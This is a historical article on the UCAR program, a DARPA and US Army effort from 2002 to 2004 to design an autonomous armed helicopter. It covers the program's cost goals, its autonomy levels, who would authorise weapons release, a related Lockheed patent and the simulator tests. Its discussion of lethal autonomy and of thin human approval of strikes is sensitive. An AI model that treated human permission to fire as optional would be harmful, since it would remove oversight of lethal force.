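# The Unmanned Combat Armed Rotorcraft (UCAR), the DARPA and US Army program for an autonomous armed helicopter

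## Why DARPA and the Army started the program, 2001 to 2003

The Unmanned Combat Armed Rotorcraft (UCAR) was a program to develop an armed helicopter with no crew on board. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran it with the US Army from 2002 to 2004, and the two planned to split the cost evenly. According to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005), the Army ended its support and DARPA also stopped work at the preliminary design stage, before anyone had built an aircraft.

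### Armed drones, unmanned jets and the Comanche

In October 2001, American Predators began firing missiles at the Taliban in Afghanistan. The Predator was a slow, remotely piloted aircraft first used for reconnaissance. Arming it meant adding a laser designator, which marks a target for a guided weapon, and then Hellfire missiles (*How the Predator Grew Teeth*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The Army had an interest in the result because its own attack helicopters carried the Hellfire, an anti-tank missile. In *Gnat Attack* (Peck, 2003), an Army official said the strikes had shown how to combine an unmanned aircraft, its weapon, nearby crewed aircraft and ground control in a real operation.

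The Army was running its own experiments with armed unmanned aircraft. It was fitting guided submunitions to its Hunter unmanned aircraft, and it had fired a Hellfire missile from a QH-50, a radio-controlled helicopter. Lewis reported in the trade magazine *Flight International* in early 2002 that the firing caused the QH-50 to crash.

DARPA already had two programs for unmanned combat jets, one with the Air Force and one with the Navy. The jets were meant to attack air defenses and other ground targets, and the Air Force version, Boeing's X-45A, was in flight tests by early 2003. UCAR followed the model of these programs, according to Warwick, another *Flight International* reporter. The jets were a precedent for letting one operator supervise several armed aircraft, but they offered little precedent for flying among trees.

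The Army was also developing a very expensive crewed helicopter, the RAH-66 Comanche, a stealthy armed scout. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Aviation* (2003), a briefing for Congress, its main job was to find enemy forces and designate targets for the AH-64 Apache, the heavier attack helicopter already in service. Both helicopters were to fit into the Objective Force, the Army's name for a future army of lighter units that would share information over a network. This force was to be built around Future Combat Systems, a planned family of armored vehicles and unmanned aircraft. In its *Future Combat Systems Solicitation*, DARPA asked industry for a ground force that could reach any part of the world within days and dominate when it got there.

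The Army intended UCAR to work alongside crewed helicopters on the same mission, with the helicopter crews directing the unmanned aircraft, an arrangement it called manned-unmanned teaming. A Comanche crew could stay behind a ridge and send a UCAR over it. The Army, which was spending $6.6 billion to develop the Comanche, was careful not to present UCAR as a substitute for it. In a longer article that autumn, Lewis reported that the Army saw armed unmanned aircraft as supplements to crewed ones in the near term and did not expect them to fly whole missions autonomously before 2020 to 2025, even then under human oversight.

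In October 2002 the Pentagon cut the planned Comanche purchase from 1,213 aircraft to 650, although the Army said it needed 819, and told the Army to speed up work on a companion unmanned aircraft. The Comanche's program manager, Col. Robert Birmingham, told FlightGlobal that the companion might be the small Shadow 200 "or even" UCAR. The first UCAR contracts were already five months old, so the cut can't explain why the program began, but Birmingham's comment suggests that by late 2002 some in the Army saw UCAR as a way to fill a gap in the helicopter fleet as well as a research project.

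### Why low flight was the hard part

The Global Hawk, the most capable unmanned aircraft of the time, could fly itself along a list of waypoints that planners gave it. This works at high altitude because the air between waypoints is almost always empty.

Don Woodbury, who managed UCAR for DARPA, wanted an aircraft that operated between 500 feet (150 meters) and "nap of the earth", following the ground so closely that hills and trees hide the aircraft. Power lines are a hazard at that height. Maps show hills but may well omit power lines, and a wire is so thin that a sensor may detect it only at close range. At 100 knots a helicopter covers about 50 meters a second, so it has about six seconds to recognize a wire detected 300 meters ahead, choose a way around it and turn. The hills that hide a helicopter from the enemy also tend to block its radio link, so it can't rely on a remote pilot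 to step in.

UCARs would also have to avoid other aircraft, since they would share the same airspace with Apaches, Comanches and each other, in darkness and bad weather. Greg Zwernemann, who ran Northrop Grumman's UCAR work, told FlightGlobal in 2003 that avoiding collisions in the air was as much a part of the problem as avoiding obstacles on the ground. DARPA was looking at passive sensors, which only receive, together with adapted versions of existing active systems, which send out a signal and measure the echo. Active sensors measure distance well, but an enemy can detect their emissions.

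The Army had a strong reason to want an unmanned aircraft for low-altitude missions, which are dangerous for crews. Helicopters fly low to survive over a battlefield, but this exposes them to rifle fire. In Iraq in 2003, heat-seeking missiles, rocket-propelled grenades and small-arms fire shot down or damaged Army and Marine helicopters, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A later Army test gives some idea of how far off the goal was. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Black Hawk flies autonomously over California*, a Black Hawk helicopter with experimental controls steered itself over 23 miles of rugged ground at 200 to 400 feet, with no prior knowledge of the terrain. It averaged 40 knots, which is slow for a helicopter, especially one under fire.

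Reliability was a separate worry. According to Lewis, unmanned aircraft had historically crashed or broken down outside combat at around 100 times the rate of crewed ones. Daryl Davidson, the head of a trade association for unmanned vehicles, told Peck that helicopters also have more parts that can fail than airplanes do. UCAR's sponsors hoped to eventually make it reliable enough for the Federal Aviation Administration to let it fly in controlled civilian airspace.

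### From Robotic Rotary Wingman to four contracts

The program was first called Robotic Rotary Wingman. The name fit the teaming idea, since a wingman is the pilot who flies alongside a leader and supports them. Lewis used both this name and UCAR in early 2002, while DARPA and the Army were still negotiating the memorandum under which they would fund the work. The program kept the name UCAR, though Woodbury was still comparing the aircraft to a wingman a year and a half later.

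On May 28, 2002, DARPA (2002) announced four teams for Phase I: Boeing (through its subsidiary McDonnell Douglas), Lockheed Martin with Bell Helicopter, Northrop Grumman, and Sikorsky with Raytheon. Each team would get about $3 million for a one-year study. Boeing and Sikorsky also built the Comanche together.

The bidders had few fixed requirements. Lewis listed four: a UCAR had to be able to operate anywhere in the world, be safe to fly over populated areas, take commands from both the air and the ground, and burn JP-8, the military's standard kerosene fuel. It also had to take off and land vertically, because it had to operate alongside Apaches and Comanches, but it did not have to be a helicopter. Bidders could propose a tiltrotor, a design with lift fans, or an aircraft whose rotor stopped in flight and became a wing. The aircraft had to survive against a wide range of air defenses and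 small arms, but stealth was not required. The teams could also propose how many UCARs should work together.

Everything else was a goal that a team could trade against other goals. One goal was for UCAR to take orders from a Comanche, a command helicopter or an existing ground post instead of having its own control station. The U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2003) also set sensor ranges of 6 to 10 kilometers for identifying targets and 2 to 6 kilometers for recognizing soldiers on foot. DARPA often sets flexible goals like these, and doing so made particular sense here because the Army did not yet know what it wanted the aircraft for. The Army was still asking whether one type should do everything or whether attack, reconnaissance, targeting and radio relay each needed its own type.

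Much of Phase I consisted of comparing concepts using simulations and cost models. Northrop Grumman, for example, spent the first months evaluating whole systems, including airframes, sensors, control arrangements and maintenance. It planned to choose a single concept by February 2003, according to SpaceDaily's *Program Review For Unmanned Combat Armed Rotorcraft Completed* (2002).

### Four phases and an unusual handover

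The program was to take eight years. The plan below combines the lengths DARPA and the trade press gave in 2002 with the dates as they stood at the start and after the first year.

| Phase | Planned length | Work | Planned dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 12 months | Four teams study concepts and costs | From May 2002 |
| II | 9 months, later about 15 | Two teams complete preliminary designs | July 2003 to September 2004 |
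| III | 30 months | One team builds and flies two demonstrators | First flight in 2005, later 2006 |
| IV | The remaining years | The same team develops a fuller "B" prototype | B-model flight in 2008; handover in 2009, later 2010 |

The expected date for entering service also moved. *Army and DARPA select teams for unmanned helicopter development* (Wilson, 2002) put it at 2013 at the earliest, but by July 2003 Northrop Grumman was giving 2015.

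The fourth phase was unusual because DARPA agreed to develop the technology further than it normally does. The Pentagon grades a technology's maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels (TRL) from 1 to 9. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory, and at level 7, a prototype works in realistic conditions. DARPA normally hands projects over at level 5 or 6. The armed service must then find the money and the will to close the gap, and many projects stall at that point. For UCAR, DARPA agreed to continue to level 7, with B-model prototypes that would have 60 to 80 percent of the final aircraft's capability, so that the Army could move directly into full-scale development.

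The Navy's unmanned jet program had stalled because nobody had agreed in advance how to move from a demonstrator to a purchase, and the Navy wanted a new study of alternatives and an open competition first. The Air Force had drawn up its plan only after the fact. Woodbury told Lewis that UCAR, by contrast, had "the commitment and resources up front".

The arrangement carried its own risks. The program had money to fly only one company's design, so nobody could compare two in the air, and the plan depended on the Army liking that design enough to skip a new competition. It also tied DARPA's project to the Army's priorities for most of a decade, and those priorities could change in that time.

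### What it was supposed to cost

DARPA's goal was a flyaway cost of $4 million to $8 million, meaning the price of one finished aircraft without development, spares or upkeep. The goal was also stated as 20 to 40 percent of a Comanche's flyaway cost, which implies that the Comanche figure used was $20 million.

The Comanche's price did not stay at $20 million, if it was ever that low. The Congressional Research Service reported that after the cut of October 2002, Army officials expected each Comanche to cost $32.3 million, a rise of a third, which implies about $24 million before. Some of the difference may be a matter of definition, since the $32.3 million is not labeled a flyaway cost. Taken at face value, it would make 20 to 40 percent of a Comanche's cost $6.5 million to $12.9 million, so a $10 million UCAR would meet the percentage goal but miss the dollar goal. The 2003 FlightGlobal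 article in which Woodbury said both surviving designs had come within range still gave the two versions of the goal side by side as if they matched. The UCAR costs were estimates for aircraft that existed only on paper, and Woodbury had earlier called the dollar figure a vision and not a requirement.

The Army's budget document set a goal of operating and sustaining the UCAR for 20 to 50 percent of what the Apache cost. Wilson gives a figure of about a quarter, which is within that range. Peck gets the running costs right but misstates the target purchase price as 20 to 40 percent less than the Comanche's, instead of 20 to 40 percent of it. That would allow a UCAR to cost two or three times what DARPA intended.

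The running-cost goal was the more ambitious of the two, I think it is fair to judge from the Apache's own bills.

According to the Congressional Research Service, an AH-64D could cost as much as $3,622 per flight hour, so UCAR's goal works out to roughly $725 to $1,810. The Army's Kiowa Warrior, an old and much simpler scout helicopter, cost about $1,600. Woodbury admitted to Lewis that the low end of the goal was less than the cost of operating a commercial aircraft with no weapons or sensors. The savings were to come from a much smaller support crew, and possibly from keeping UCARs in storage in peacetime while soldiers trained on simulators.

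Lewis also gave two versions of the program's cost, reporting in one article that the Army had promised to share the $500 million cost of the full demonstration, and in the other that the Army would spend $500 million itself. The first version is almost certainly right. The U.S. Army described UCAR as a 50-50 split with DARPA, so an Army share of $500 million would mean a billion-dollar program, and the Army had not set aside nearly that much for its half. The budget project that contained UCAR came to about $460 million for fiscal years 2004 to 2009, and it also had to pay for another unmanned helicopter, new drive trains and airframe research. In the first two of those years, UCAR was due to receive $34 million of the project's $113 million. An Army share of $250 million would fit within that budget.

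### Two teams go forward

Phase I ended with a review of each team's concept and of the requirements for a demonstrator. In July 2003 DARPA and the Army chose Lockheed Martin with Bell, for $9.43 million, and Northrop Grumman, for $8.7 million (DARPA, 2003). Northrop Grumman's announcement, carried in SpaceDaily's *Northrop Grumman To Advance Design Of Unmanned Combat Armed Rotorcraft* (2003), puts its award at $7.8 million. One of the two sources may have swapped the digits.

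Woodbury's only explanation for the choice was that the winners' concepts were the most innovative and compelling. Both of the Comanche's builders had led losing teams, though Sikorsky soon returned as a partner of Northrop Grumman. The two winning teams had until September 2004 to turn their concepts into preliminary designs, after which DARPA and the Army expected to pick one team to build and fly two demonstrators.

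## How the autonomy was meant to work, and what people would decide

The managers of the two teams that went forward in July 2003 talked mostly about software, though each team also had a helicopter to design. Greg Zwernemann of Northrop Grumman told FlightGlobal that the key challenge was writing software well beyond anything unmanned aircraft then used. Under the plan, a person would tell a group of UCARs what to achieve, and the aircraft would work out how to do it. A person would become involved again when one of the aircraft had found a target and was ready to fire.

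### The Pentagon's ten-step scale

In 2000 the Office of the Secretary of Defense needed a way to measure autonomy for a research initiative on fixed-wing aircraft, which led to a scale of ten "autonomous control levels". *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), the Pentagon's 25-year plan for unmanned aircraft, charts the scale with a short label for each level. The right-hand column below adds the ratings that Don Woodbury, DARPA's program manager, gave UCAR in a 2003 FlightGlobal article.

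| Level | Label | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remotely guided | Predator |
| 2 | Real-time health and diagnosis | |
| 3 | Adapt to failures and flight conditions | Fire Scout (3 to 4) |
| 4 | Onboard route replan | Fire Scout (3 to 4) |
| 5 | Group coordination | |
| 6 | Group tactical replan | |
| 7 | Group tactical goals | UCAR's goal (7 to 9) |
| 8 | Distributed control | UCAR's goal (7 to 9) |
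| 9 | Group strategic goals | UCAR's goal (7 to 9) |
| 10 | Fully autonomous swarms | |

Northrop Grumman was already testing the Fire Scout, a smaller unmanned helicopter. *Darpa Losing Control of Killer Drones* (2005) quotes Jefferson Morris of the trade paper *Aerospace Daily*, who thought UCAR would have been the most autonomous unmanned aircraft ever built.

Almost every label from level 5 up describes a group, so an aircraft that flies alone can hardly get past level 4, however good its software is. Much of UCAR's high rating therefore came from teamwork. The labels are also ambiguous. For example, "group tactical goals" could mean that a person gives the group a goal or that the group picks its own, an important difference when the aircraft carry missiles. Woodbury probably meant that a person gives the goal, since people were to give UCARs their top-level tasks.

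The rating can't show who decides to fire, because none of its labels covers weapons. A Predator at level 1 could fire a missile, while a UCAR at level 9 might still have to wait for a person's permission. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control*, a study of control stations for several drones, instead sets separate levels for allocating tasks, planning routes, analyzing images and controlling weapons. UCAR would have scored high on such a measure for tasks and routes and much lower for weapons.

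Confusion over the word "autonomy" was common at the time and did not clear up quickly. Daryl Davidson, the trade association head, told Peck that many government laboratories could not agree on what it meant. According to War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, different writers' levels of autonomy rarely match, and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later gave up on levels altogether.

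### One mission, from objective to shot

No UCAR ever flew the sequence below. It is the plan as the program's managers described it in 2002 and 2003.

A mission would start with an objective, such as searching a valley for hidden rocket launchers. A crewed aircraft, such as a Comanche or a Black Hawk fitted out as a flying command post, could give the order. Dan Rice, who ran Lockheed Martin's UCAR work, told Flight International that the Black Hawk would have a higher level of control. He gave no reason there, but the Comanche's crew of two also had to fly and fight.

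Planners would assign tasks to the crewed and unmanned aircraft together, since the two would carry different sensors and weapons. They would not draw a route for the UCARs. Zwernemann expected very little advance planning beyond setting the objective, which software on the aircraft would break down into actions.

The UCARs would then divide the tasks among themselves, based on the condition of each aircraft and the fuel and weapons left across the team. If the enemy shot one down, or new information arrived, they would divide the tasks again during the flight. This replanning was central to the program, because if only a person could repair the plan, that person would be busy throughout the mission. Woodbury expected packs of four to eight UCARs, although the Army would choose the mix: five or six UCARs to one crewed aircraft, one to one, or UCARs by themselves.

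Each aircraft would fly its part of the plan close to the ground, steering itself around hills, wires, air defenses and other aircraft. As it flew, it would search mainly for camouflaged or hidden targets rather than tanks in the open. The Army could fit different sensors for different missions, including ordinary and infrared cameras, radar, and ladar, which measures shapes with a laser. Using several kinds of sensor helps against camouflage because a net that hides a vehicle's heat may still let laser light through its gaps. UCARs could also view the same object from different places and use data from other aircraft.

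When the sensors found a likely target, the UCAR would send a small picture of it, called an image "chip", to a person in a crewed helicopter or command post. That person would approve or refuse the shot. If they approved, the UCAR could fire its own missile or mark the target with a laser for a missile fired by someone else.

An aircraft hidden behind hills has a weak radio link, so a small picture is easier to send. *UAV Roadmap 2002* predicted that aircraft in general would send down results instead of raw data as onboard processors improved faster than radio links. The managers did not tell FlightGlobal what a UCAR would do if it sent the picture and received no answer.

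### Why the sensors had to see farther

The U.S. Army wanted the sensors to identify targets at 6 to 10 kilometers and recognize soldiers on foot at 2 to 6 kilometers. Recognizing an object means telling what class it belongs to, such as a tank or a person, and identifying it means telling which kind of tank it is. The range for soldiers was shorter because a person is much smaller than a vehicle.

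Woodbury described the goal to Lewis as two to three times the range of existing systems. If both descriptions refer to the same goal, existing sensors could identify a target at between 2 and 5 kilometers. A Hellfire missile can reach about 8 kilometers. A person who had to approve each shot would therefore have had to wait until the aircraft was much closer to the target, and to the enemy's guns, than the missile required. Longer-range sensors would let that person identify the target from farther away.

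It would also give the person time to look again or ask for a view from another aircraft. A UCAR flying at 100 knots takes over a minute and a half to close from 8 kilometers to 3.

The program was still a long way from doing this in combat. *Darpa Readies UCAR Downselect* (Wall, 2004) reported that target recognition had reached technology readiness level 4, the laboratory stage.

Aviation Week's *From The Archives* (2024), a look back at the magazine's UCAR cover story of September 2004, describes an aircraft that would distinguish combatants from non-combatants. That goes well beyond the Army's stated goal, which was only to recognize "dismounted infantry". A good enough sensor might show that someone is carrying a rifle, but not whether that person is an enemy soldier, a village guard or a farmer, and a soldier trying to surrender may look much like one who isn't. Observing behavior over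 time and knowing who lives in the area both help, but better optics wouldn't provide either. Combatant status also depends on law and circumstance, so it's doubtful that any sensor of the time could have met the claim as worded.

### The software in a Lockheed Martin patent

The managers described what the software would do but said little about how. The best public guide to one team's approach is probably U.S. patent 7,451,023, *Collaborative system for a team of unmanned vehicles* (Appleby, Franke and colleagues, 2008), which describes a system for aircraft that plan and fly missions as a team. Lockheed Martin filed the application in July 2005, after UCAR had ended.

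The patent never names UCAR, so the connection is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Three of the six inventors lived in or near Owego, New York, where Lockheed Martin ran its UCAR work. The others lived in New Jersey, Delaware and Massachusetts, and Lockheed Martin (2004) listed its Advanced Technology Laboratories, in New Jersey, and the Draper Laboratory, in Massachusetts, as UCAR team members. The subject also fits, since the patent covers flying low behind terrain, finding infantry on foot, and taking orders from a crewed aircraft. Three of the inventors also wrote a conference paper on a similar theme, *Collaborative Autonomy for Manned/Unmanned Teams* (Jameson, Franke and colleagues, 2005).

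The system has six components:

- Mission Planning turns objectives and limits into plans for routes, sensors, communications and weapons.
- Collaboration assigns roles, passes messages, and checks the identity of whoever is giving the orders.
- Situational Awareness merges reports from the aircraft's own sensors, its teammates and outside sources into one shared picture.
- Contingency Management compares that picture with the plan and raises an alert when the plan will no longer work.
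- Air Vehicle Management flies the aircraft, and can dodge a threat or obstacle at once.
- Resource Meta-Control shares out computing power and memory among the other five.

At the start of a mission, one aircraft splits the objective into tasks and sends them to its teammates. Each teammate plans its own task, so the first aircraft only has to send short descriptions over a poor radio link. The first aircraft then collects the finished plans, removes conflicts between them and sends the full plan to every aircraft. If an aircraft later finds an unmapped obstacle, it can use the full plan to identify a teammate due to fly the same way and start a new team plan before that teammate gets there.

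When something goes wrong, the system first tries to solve the problem on the affected aircraft. If a camera fails, for example, Contingency Management identifies the affected tasks and requests a new plan from Mission Planning for that aircraft alone. If the aircraft can't do a task without the camera, the software tries to hand the task to a teammate. If no teammate can take it, the whole team replans. The system alerts the person in control, usually someone in a crewed aircraft, only if that also fails, and then waits for new instructions.

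This order keeps small problems away from a busy crew. But the crew hears about a problem only after the software has run out of options, and may then have to understand a complicated situation quickly.

In the patent by Appleby and colleagues, people can approve plans before a mission and during the flight, but their approval isn't always required. A commander typically reviews the mission plan before the aircraft carry it out, but the patent allows for missions without that review. In one example of replanning during a flight, the system tells the controller the new plan and starts to follow it without waiting for an answer.

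Whether the aircraft needs a person's permission to fire depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may use weapons. In the patent's example, a threat appears without warning. The aircraft takes evasive action, and the software selects an attack as the best response, prepares it, and requests permission because the rules may require it. A commander can also give the system a list of authorized targets before the mission, which would let a person choose the targets in advance without approving each shot.

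Patents tend to use permissive wording to cover as many versions of an invention as possible, so the word "may" in this one is poor evidence that Lockheed Martin planned to let UCARs fire without permission. It does suggest that the company saw the need for permission as a setting that commanders would choose, rather than a fixed part of the design.

### Who would decide to fire

DARPA's public position on the human role hardly changed during the program. In its May 2002 announcement, DARPA wrote that UCAR would rely on a human controller "primarily for tasking and final weapons release authorization". Woodbury told Lewis that the aim was to "break the tether, but keep the man in the loop" for those two functions. Controllers would supervise everything else without handling the details.

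Col. Waldo Carmona, who commanded the Army's aviation technology directorate, sounded more cautious in the same article. He complained that people used "fully autonomous" too freely, and said it should mean a machine that can carry out a mission without human input, learn from its surroundings and decide what to do when they change. UCAR would be semi-autonomous, with people in the loop, and would use software from an earlier Army project that helped helicopter crews make decisions.

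Woodbury and Carmona both wanted people involved, and they disagreed more about terminology than about the aircraft. Carmona's term, "fully autonomous", corresponds to about level 10 on the Pentagon's scale, while Woodbury placed UCAR one to three levels lower.

Wall's 2004 account is harder to reconcile with theirs. It describes a system that could independently find and attack targets, "even armed individuals", while human controllers gave only the most basic instructions. Few readers would take that to include a yes or no before each shot, although it could. Most likely, Wall was describing the aircraft's intended capabilities and Woodbury the limits people would place on them. An aircraft that can find a target, plan the attack and aim the weapon can act alone once someone removes the requirement to ask permission.

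The patent, if it does come from UCAR, supports this reading. *UAV Roadmap 2002* also said the armed services would probably need adjustable levels of autonomy to suit different rules of engagement, from peacekeeping to full-scale combat.

People gave partly political reasons for keeping a human in the decision. Peck wrote in 2003 that it was "political fantasy", for the time being, to expect such aircraft to fire without human intervention, and that the Army was wary of using the word "autonomous" about armed drones. Carmona said the technology for unmanned combat air patrols already existed, but that "ideologically we're not ready for Judge Dredd", a comic-book policeman who is also judge and executioner. Political limits like these could change if the politics changed. Lewis reported human "oversight" as the condition for the Army's later autonomous missions. This is also looser than requiring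 human permission, since an overseer may only need to step in when something looks wrong.

### What a person could judge from a small image

The value of requiring permission for every shot would depend on what the person giving it could see. Rice told FlightGlobal that UCARs would keep the crewed aircraft safe and aware but "not necessarily in the middle of the action". A crew behind a ridge would have no direct view of the target and might have to rely mostly on the chip.

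A rough calculation suggests that an infrared image of a distant soldier might show little detail. Suppose a camera spreads 640 pixels across a view one degree wide. At 6 kilometers, the far end of the Army's goal for soldiers on foot, each pixel covers about 16 centimeters. A standing soldier is then about 11 pixels tall and 3 wide, and a rifle is thinner than one pixel. At 2 kilometers the soldier is about 33 pixels tall, enough to make out a posture and perhaps a weapon. These figures assume a single camera, and a narrower view or a second sensor would provide more detail. The same camera would also show a tank in much more detail, because a tank is several meters long.

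A small cropped picture also leaves out the target's surroundings. A vehicle may look like a launcher by itself but like a farm truck when the barn next to it is visible. The software also chooses which pictures to send, so a person can reject a wrong target but can't notice one the software missed. This kind of approval would probably work well for catching obvious errors, such as targeting a friendly vehicle, and poorly for catching errors that only context reveals.

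The number of aircraft makes this harder. If eight UCARs each sent one image chip every two minutes, the person reviewing them would get a new one every 15 seconds, possibly while flying a helicopter close to the ground. At that rate, the reviewer would be tempted to approve whatever the software had labeled a target. A command Black Hawk could carry more people to share the job, but the images would have to reach that helicopter.

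Woodbury knew that the idea could fail because of the crew's workload. Woodbury told FlightGlobal that UCAR was meant to reduce that workload, and DARPA planned simulations with a pilot in the cockpit to test whether it would. Workload was still a problem for similar projects after UCAR ended. *Manned-Unmanned Teaming of Aircraft* (McLaughlin, 2013), a review for Canada's defense research agency, describes a German project that began in 2007 and aimed to let a helicopter crew of two control three drones, fewer than the smallest UCAR pack. Its trials showed that teaming had potential but that the crew's workload was difficult to get right.

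## The two designs, their tests and the Army's withdrawal, 2003 to 2005

From July 2003, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman each had to design an aircraft to carry this software. Woodbury told FlightGlobal that both designs were about the size of the Army's Kiowa Warrior scout helicopter. Both teams left out the tail rotor and shaped their aircraft for stealth, although DARPA had not required it.

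### Lockheed Martin and Bell: a wing and a thruster

Bell Helicopter designed the aircraft for Lockheed Martin's team. According to Lockheed Martin, Bell analyzed 13 concepts, from helicopters with slowed rotors to very fast aircraft with lift fans in their wings. It chose a compound helicopter, which has a wing, an extra source of thrust, or both, to help the rotor in forward flight.

An ordinary helicopter's rotor both lifts the aircraft and pulls it forward. On one side the blades sweep backward, and the faster the helicopter flies, the less air they meet and the less they lift, which limits its speed. Bell's wing would carry some of the weight in fast flight and a thruster in the tail would push the aircraft forward, so the rotor could turn more slowly. Bell expected a speed of more than 170 knots. Rice, Lockheed Martin's program manager, wanted that speed so UCARs could keep up with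 Apaches and Comanches.

Bell's thruster would also replace the tail rotor, which normally stops the main rotor from twisting the helicopter's body in the opposite direction. The thruster would push both sideways and forward, saving the weight of a second device. Bell expected the slower main rotor and the missing tail rotor to make the aircraft much quieter as well.

In a hover, a wing adds weight and blocks some of the air that the rotor pushes down. Hot air at altitude is thin, which makes hovering harder still. Bell therefore designed the aircraft to climb at 500 feet per minute from 6,000 feet on a 95-degree Fahrenheit day, a standard the Army was then developing. Bell also considered a turbocharged internal combustion engine that would have kept the aircraft up for longer than nine hours, but found that the benefit did not justify the extra weight.

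Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, the division behind the F-117 stealth fighter, handled the stealth features. La Franchi, a *Flight International* reporter, thought the airframe resembled the F-117. All weapons would go in internal bays, since external missiles reflect radar. The company's Owego division led the team, its missile division supplied sensors and weapons, and its Advanced Technology Laboratories worked on combining sensor data. Among the outside partners, Draper brought expertise in control systems, while Harris and DRS Technologies worked on communications. Raytheon, whose own team with Sikorsky had lost in Phase I, joined to work on radar and infrared sensors.

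### Northrop Grumman and Kaman: two rotors that mesh

Northrop Grumman's aircraft had two side-by-side rotors with two blades each. They turned in opposite directions, timed so that the blades of one passed between the blades of the other. Their twisting forces canceled out, so the aircraft needed no tail rotor and could put nearly all its engine power into lift. Kaman, which designed the aircraft with Northrop Grumman and Sikorsky, already used this layout in its K-MAX, a helicopter built to lift heavy loads on a cable.

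The layout is good for hovering and carrying weight but isn't known for speed. Zwernemann told FlightGlobal that the design could match the speed of helicopters with two rotors on one axis, some of which exceed 200 knots. A later FlightGlobal article, based on details that DARPA released in 2004, gives no speed for it but lists a maximum endurance of 10.6 hours and a range of 1,780 kilometers. If both figures describe the same flight, the average speed is about 90 knots. This doesn't disprove Zwernemann's claim, because helicopters fly well below their top speed when staying up as long as possible.

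Northrop Grumman's Integrated Systems division, which had developed the Global Hawk, led the team, and another division supplied the sensors. BAE Systems worked on mission management and L-3 Communications on data links. Lockheed Martin also listed L-3 as a partner.

The figures below are design estimates, mostly from DARPA's release. The gross weight of the Lockheed Martin aircraft comes from Bell.

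| | Lockheed Martin and Bell | Northrop Grumman and Kaman |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2,500 kg (5,500 lb) gross | 2,900 kg armed, 4,000 kg maximum |
| Speed | 170 knots cruising, over 180 in a dash | No figure |
| Endurance | 4.5 hours fully armed, 9.5 at most | 10.6 hours with an extra fuel tank |
| Load | 320 kg (700 lb) of weapons and sensors | Four Hellfires in internal bays, plus sensors |
| Size | No figure | 11 m long including blades, rotors 9.75 m across |

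Both teams offered the same kinds of sensors: ordinary and infrared cameras, laser radar, radar that could pick out moving targets, receivers for enemy signals, and detectors for nuclear, biological and chemical contamination. The Lockheed Martin aircraft would have had little weight to spare for all of these, because four Hellfire missiles at about 100 pounds each would have left 300 pounds for the sensors and missile launchers.

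A gun would have taken up more of that weight. In 2003 Rice had not decided whether to include one, because a gun is useful against people and light vehicles but heavy and hard to integrate. Northrop Grumman planned a 25mm gun for close range, along with Hellfires or guided rockets.

After the program ended, Trimble, another *Flight International* reporter, described the two designs as based on a modified Bell 407, a commercial helicopter, and on the K-MAX. The designs did originate with those helicopters, and Woodbury had called the Lockheed Martin aircraft a derivative of the 407 with "a cleaner shape". But both teams went beyond converting an existing helicopter. Bell had added a wing and replaced the tail, and the rotors planned for UCAR were about two-thirds the diameter of the K-MAX's, which are about 14.7 meters across.

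### Teaming in simulators

Both companies held their preliminary design reviews in July 2004 and used simulators to test how UCARs would work with an Apache. Lockheed Martin ran its simulation at Owego in late July. An Army pilot flew the Apache alongside several simulated UCARs, in scenarios that Army personnel supplied. Lockheed Martin reported that all its command and control concepts worked and that the UCARs adjusted to changes on the battlefield without help. DARPA had originally planned to simulate one UCAR with one helicopter and extrapolate from there, so this test was harder than the plan required.

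Northrop Grumman ran at least four teaming simulations. The first, in July, was for officials from DARPA, the Army and the Navy. In another, on August 12, the company linked a simulation in Washington to a mock-up in Florida of the E-10, a planned Air Force command aircraft, and the mock-up sent target information to the simulated UCARs (SpaceWar, *Key Risk-Reduction Milestone Achieved For Unmanned Rotorcraft Program*, 2004). In December, two Army aviators flew an Apache cockpit simulator in San Diego and gave the company feedback on the system.

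The most informative test came in a review just before the December simulation. Government officials made unscripted changes to the scenario and the threats to see whether the mission software could handle them. In a statement carried by Northrop Grumman (2004), Woodbury said the software responded effectively. This is better evidence than a company's demonstration of its own scenario, because the company did not choose the changes. However, Woodbury was trying to keep the program going at the time, and gave no figure for how often the software succeeded or failed.

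DARPA had wanted the simulations to test crew workload, but neither company's announcements include a measurement of it. *Robo-Copter*, a September 2004 article on Military.com, cites an *Aviation Week* report that simulated helicopter teams with unmanned aircraft were deadlier and harder to shoot down, and that the unmanned aircraft could attack more aggressively because no pilot was at risk. Such results depend heavily on the programmers' assumptions. If a simulated sensor recognizes nearly every target, the simulated team will do well even if no one can build that sensor.

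### Sensor trials and the RMAX flights

Lockheed Martin's team tested sensors during Phase II. Its missile division pointed an infrared camera and a laser radar at "difficult target classes" and recorded data from both at the same time. Engineers need simultaneous recordings to write software that combines data from the two sensors. Raytheon flew a millimeter-wave radar and tested a wide-angle infrared sensor on the ground.

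Lockheed Martin concluded that the camera and laser radar had "excellent potential" for recognizing targets autonomously, and that Raytheon's tests had proved both of its sensors feasible for a low-flying aircraft. The second conclusion is too strong for the infrared sensor, which had not been flown. The company gave no ranges or error rates, so nobody can compare the results with the Army's range goals.

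Wall's report that target recognition had reached technology readiness level 4, the laboratory stage, is consistent with this. Level 4 goes beyond a design on paper, but it doesn't show that the components will work on a vibrating helicopter, in rain or dust, or against an enemy who is trying to hide. Only level 7, DARPA's goal for the handover, would have required evidence of that.

Northrop Grumman did fly something, though not a UCAR. It used a Yamaha RMAX, a small unmanned helicopter, as a stand-in and paid for the flights itself. By early November 2004 it had made more than 60 flights totaling more than 35 hours, according to SpaceDaily's *Northrop Grumman Demonstrates Key Technologies For Army Unmanned Armed Rotorcraft Program* (2004). The company described three sets of flights:

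- On August 2, at a Marine Corps air station near San Diego, it tested hardware and software from UCAR's vehicle management system, the part that flies the aircraft. Northrop Grumman had first developed the system for the Global Hawk.
- From September 9 to 14, at Fort Rucker in Alabama, operators flew the RMAX by remote control. Its camera sent live video to a simulated battle in which Marines cleared a city.
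- On October 7, at Camp Pendleton in California, an operator flew the RMAX up to 200 feet by remote control and then handed over to the software. The RMAX flew autonomously for about eight minutes before landing under remote control.

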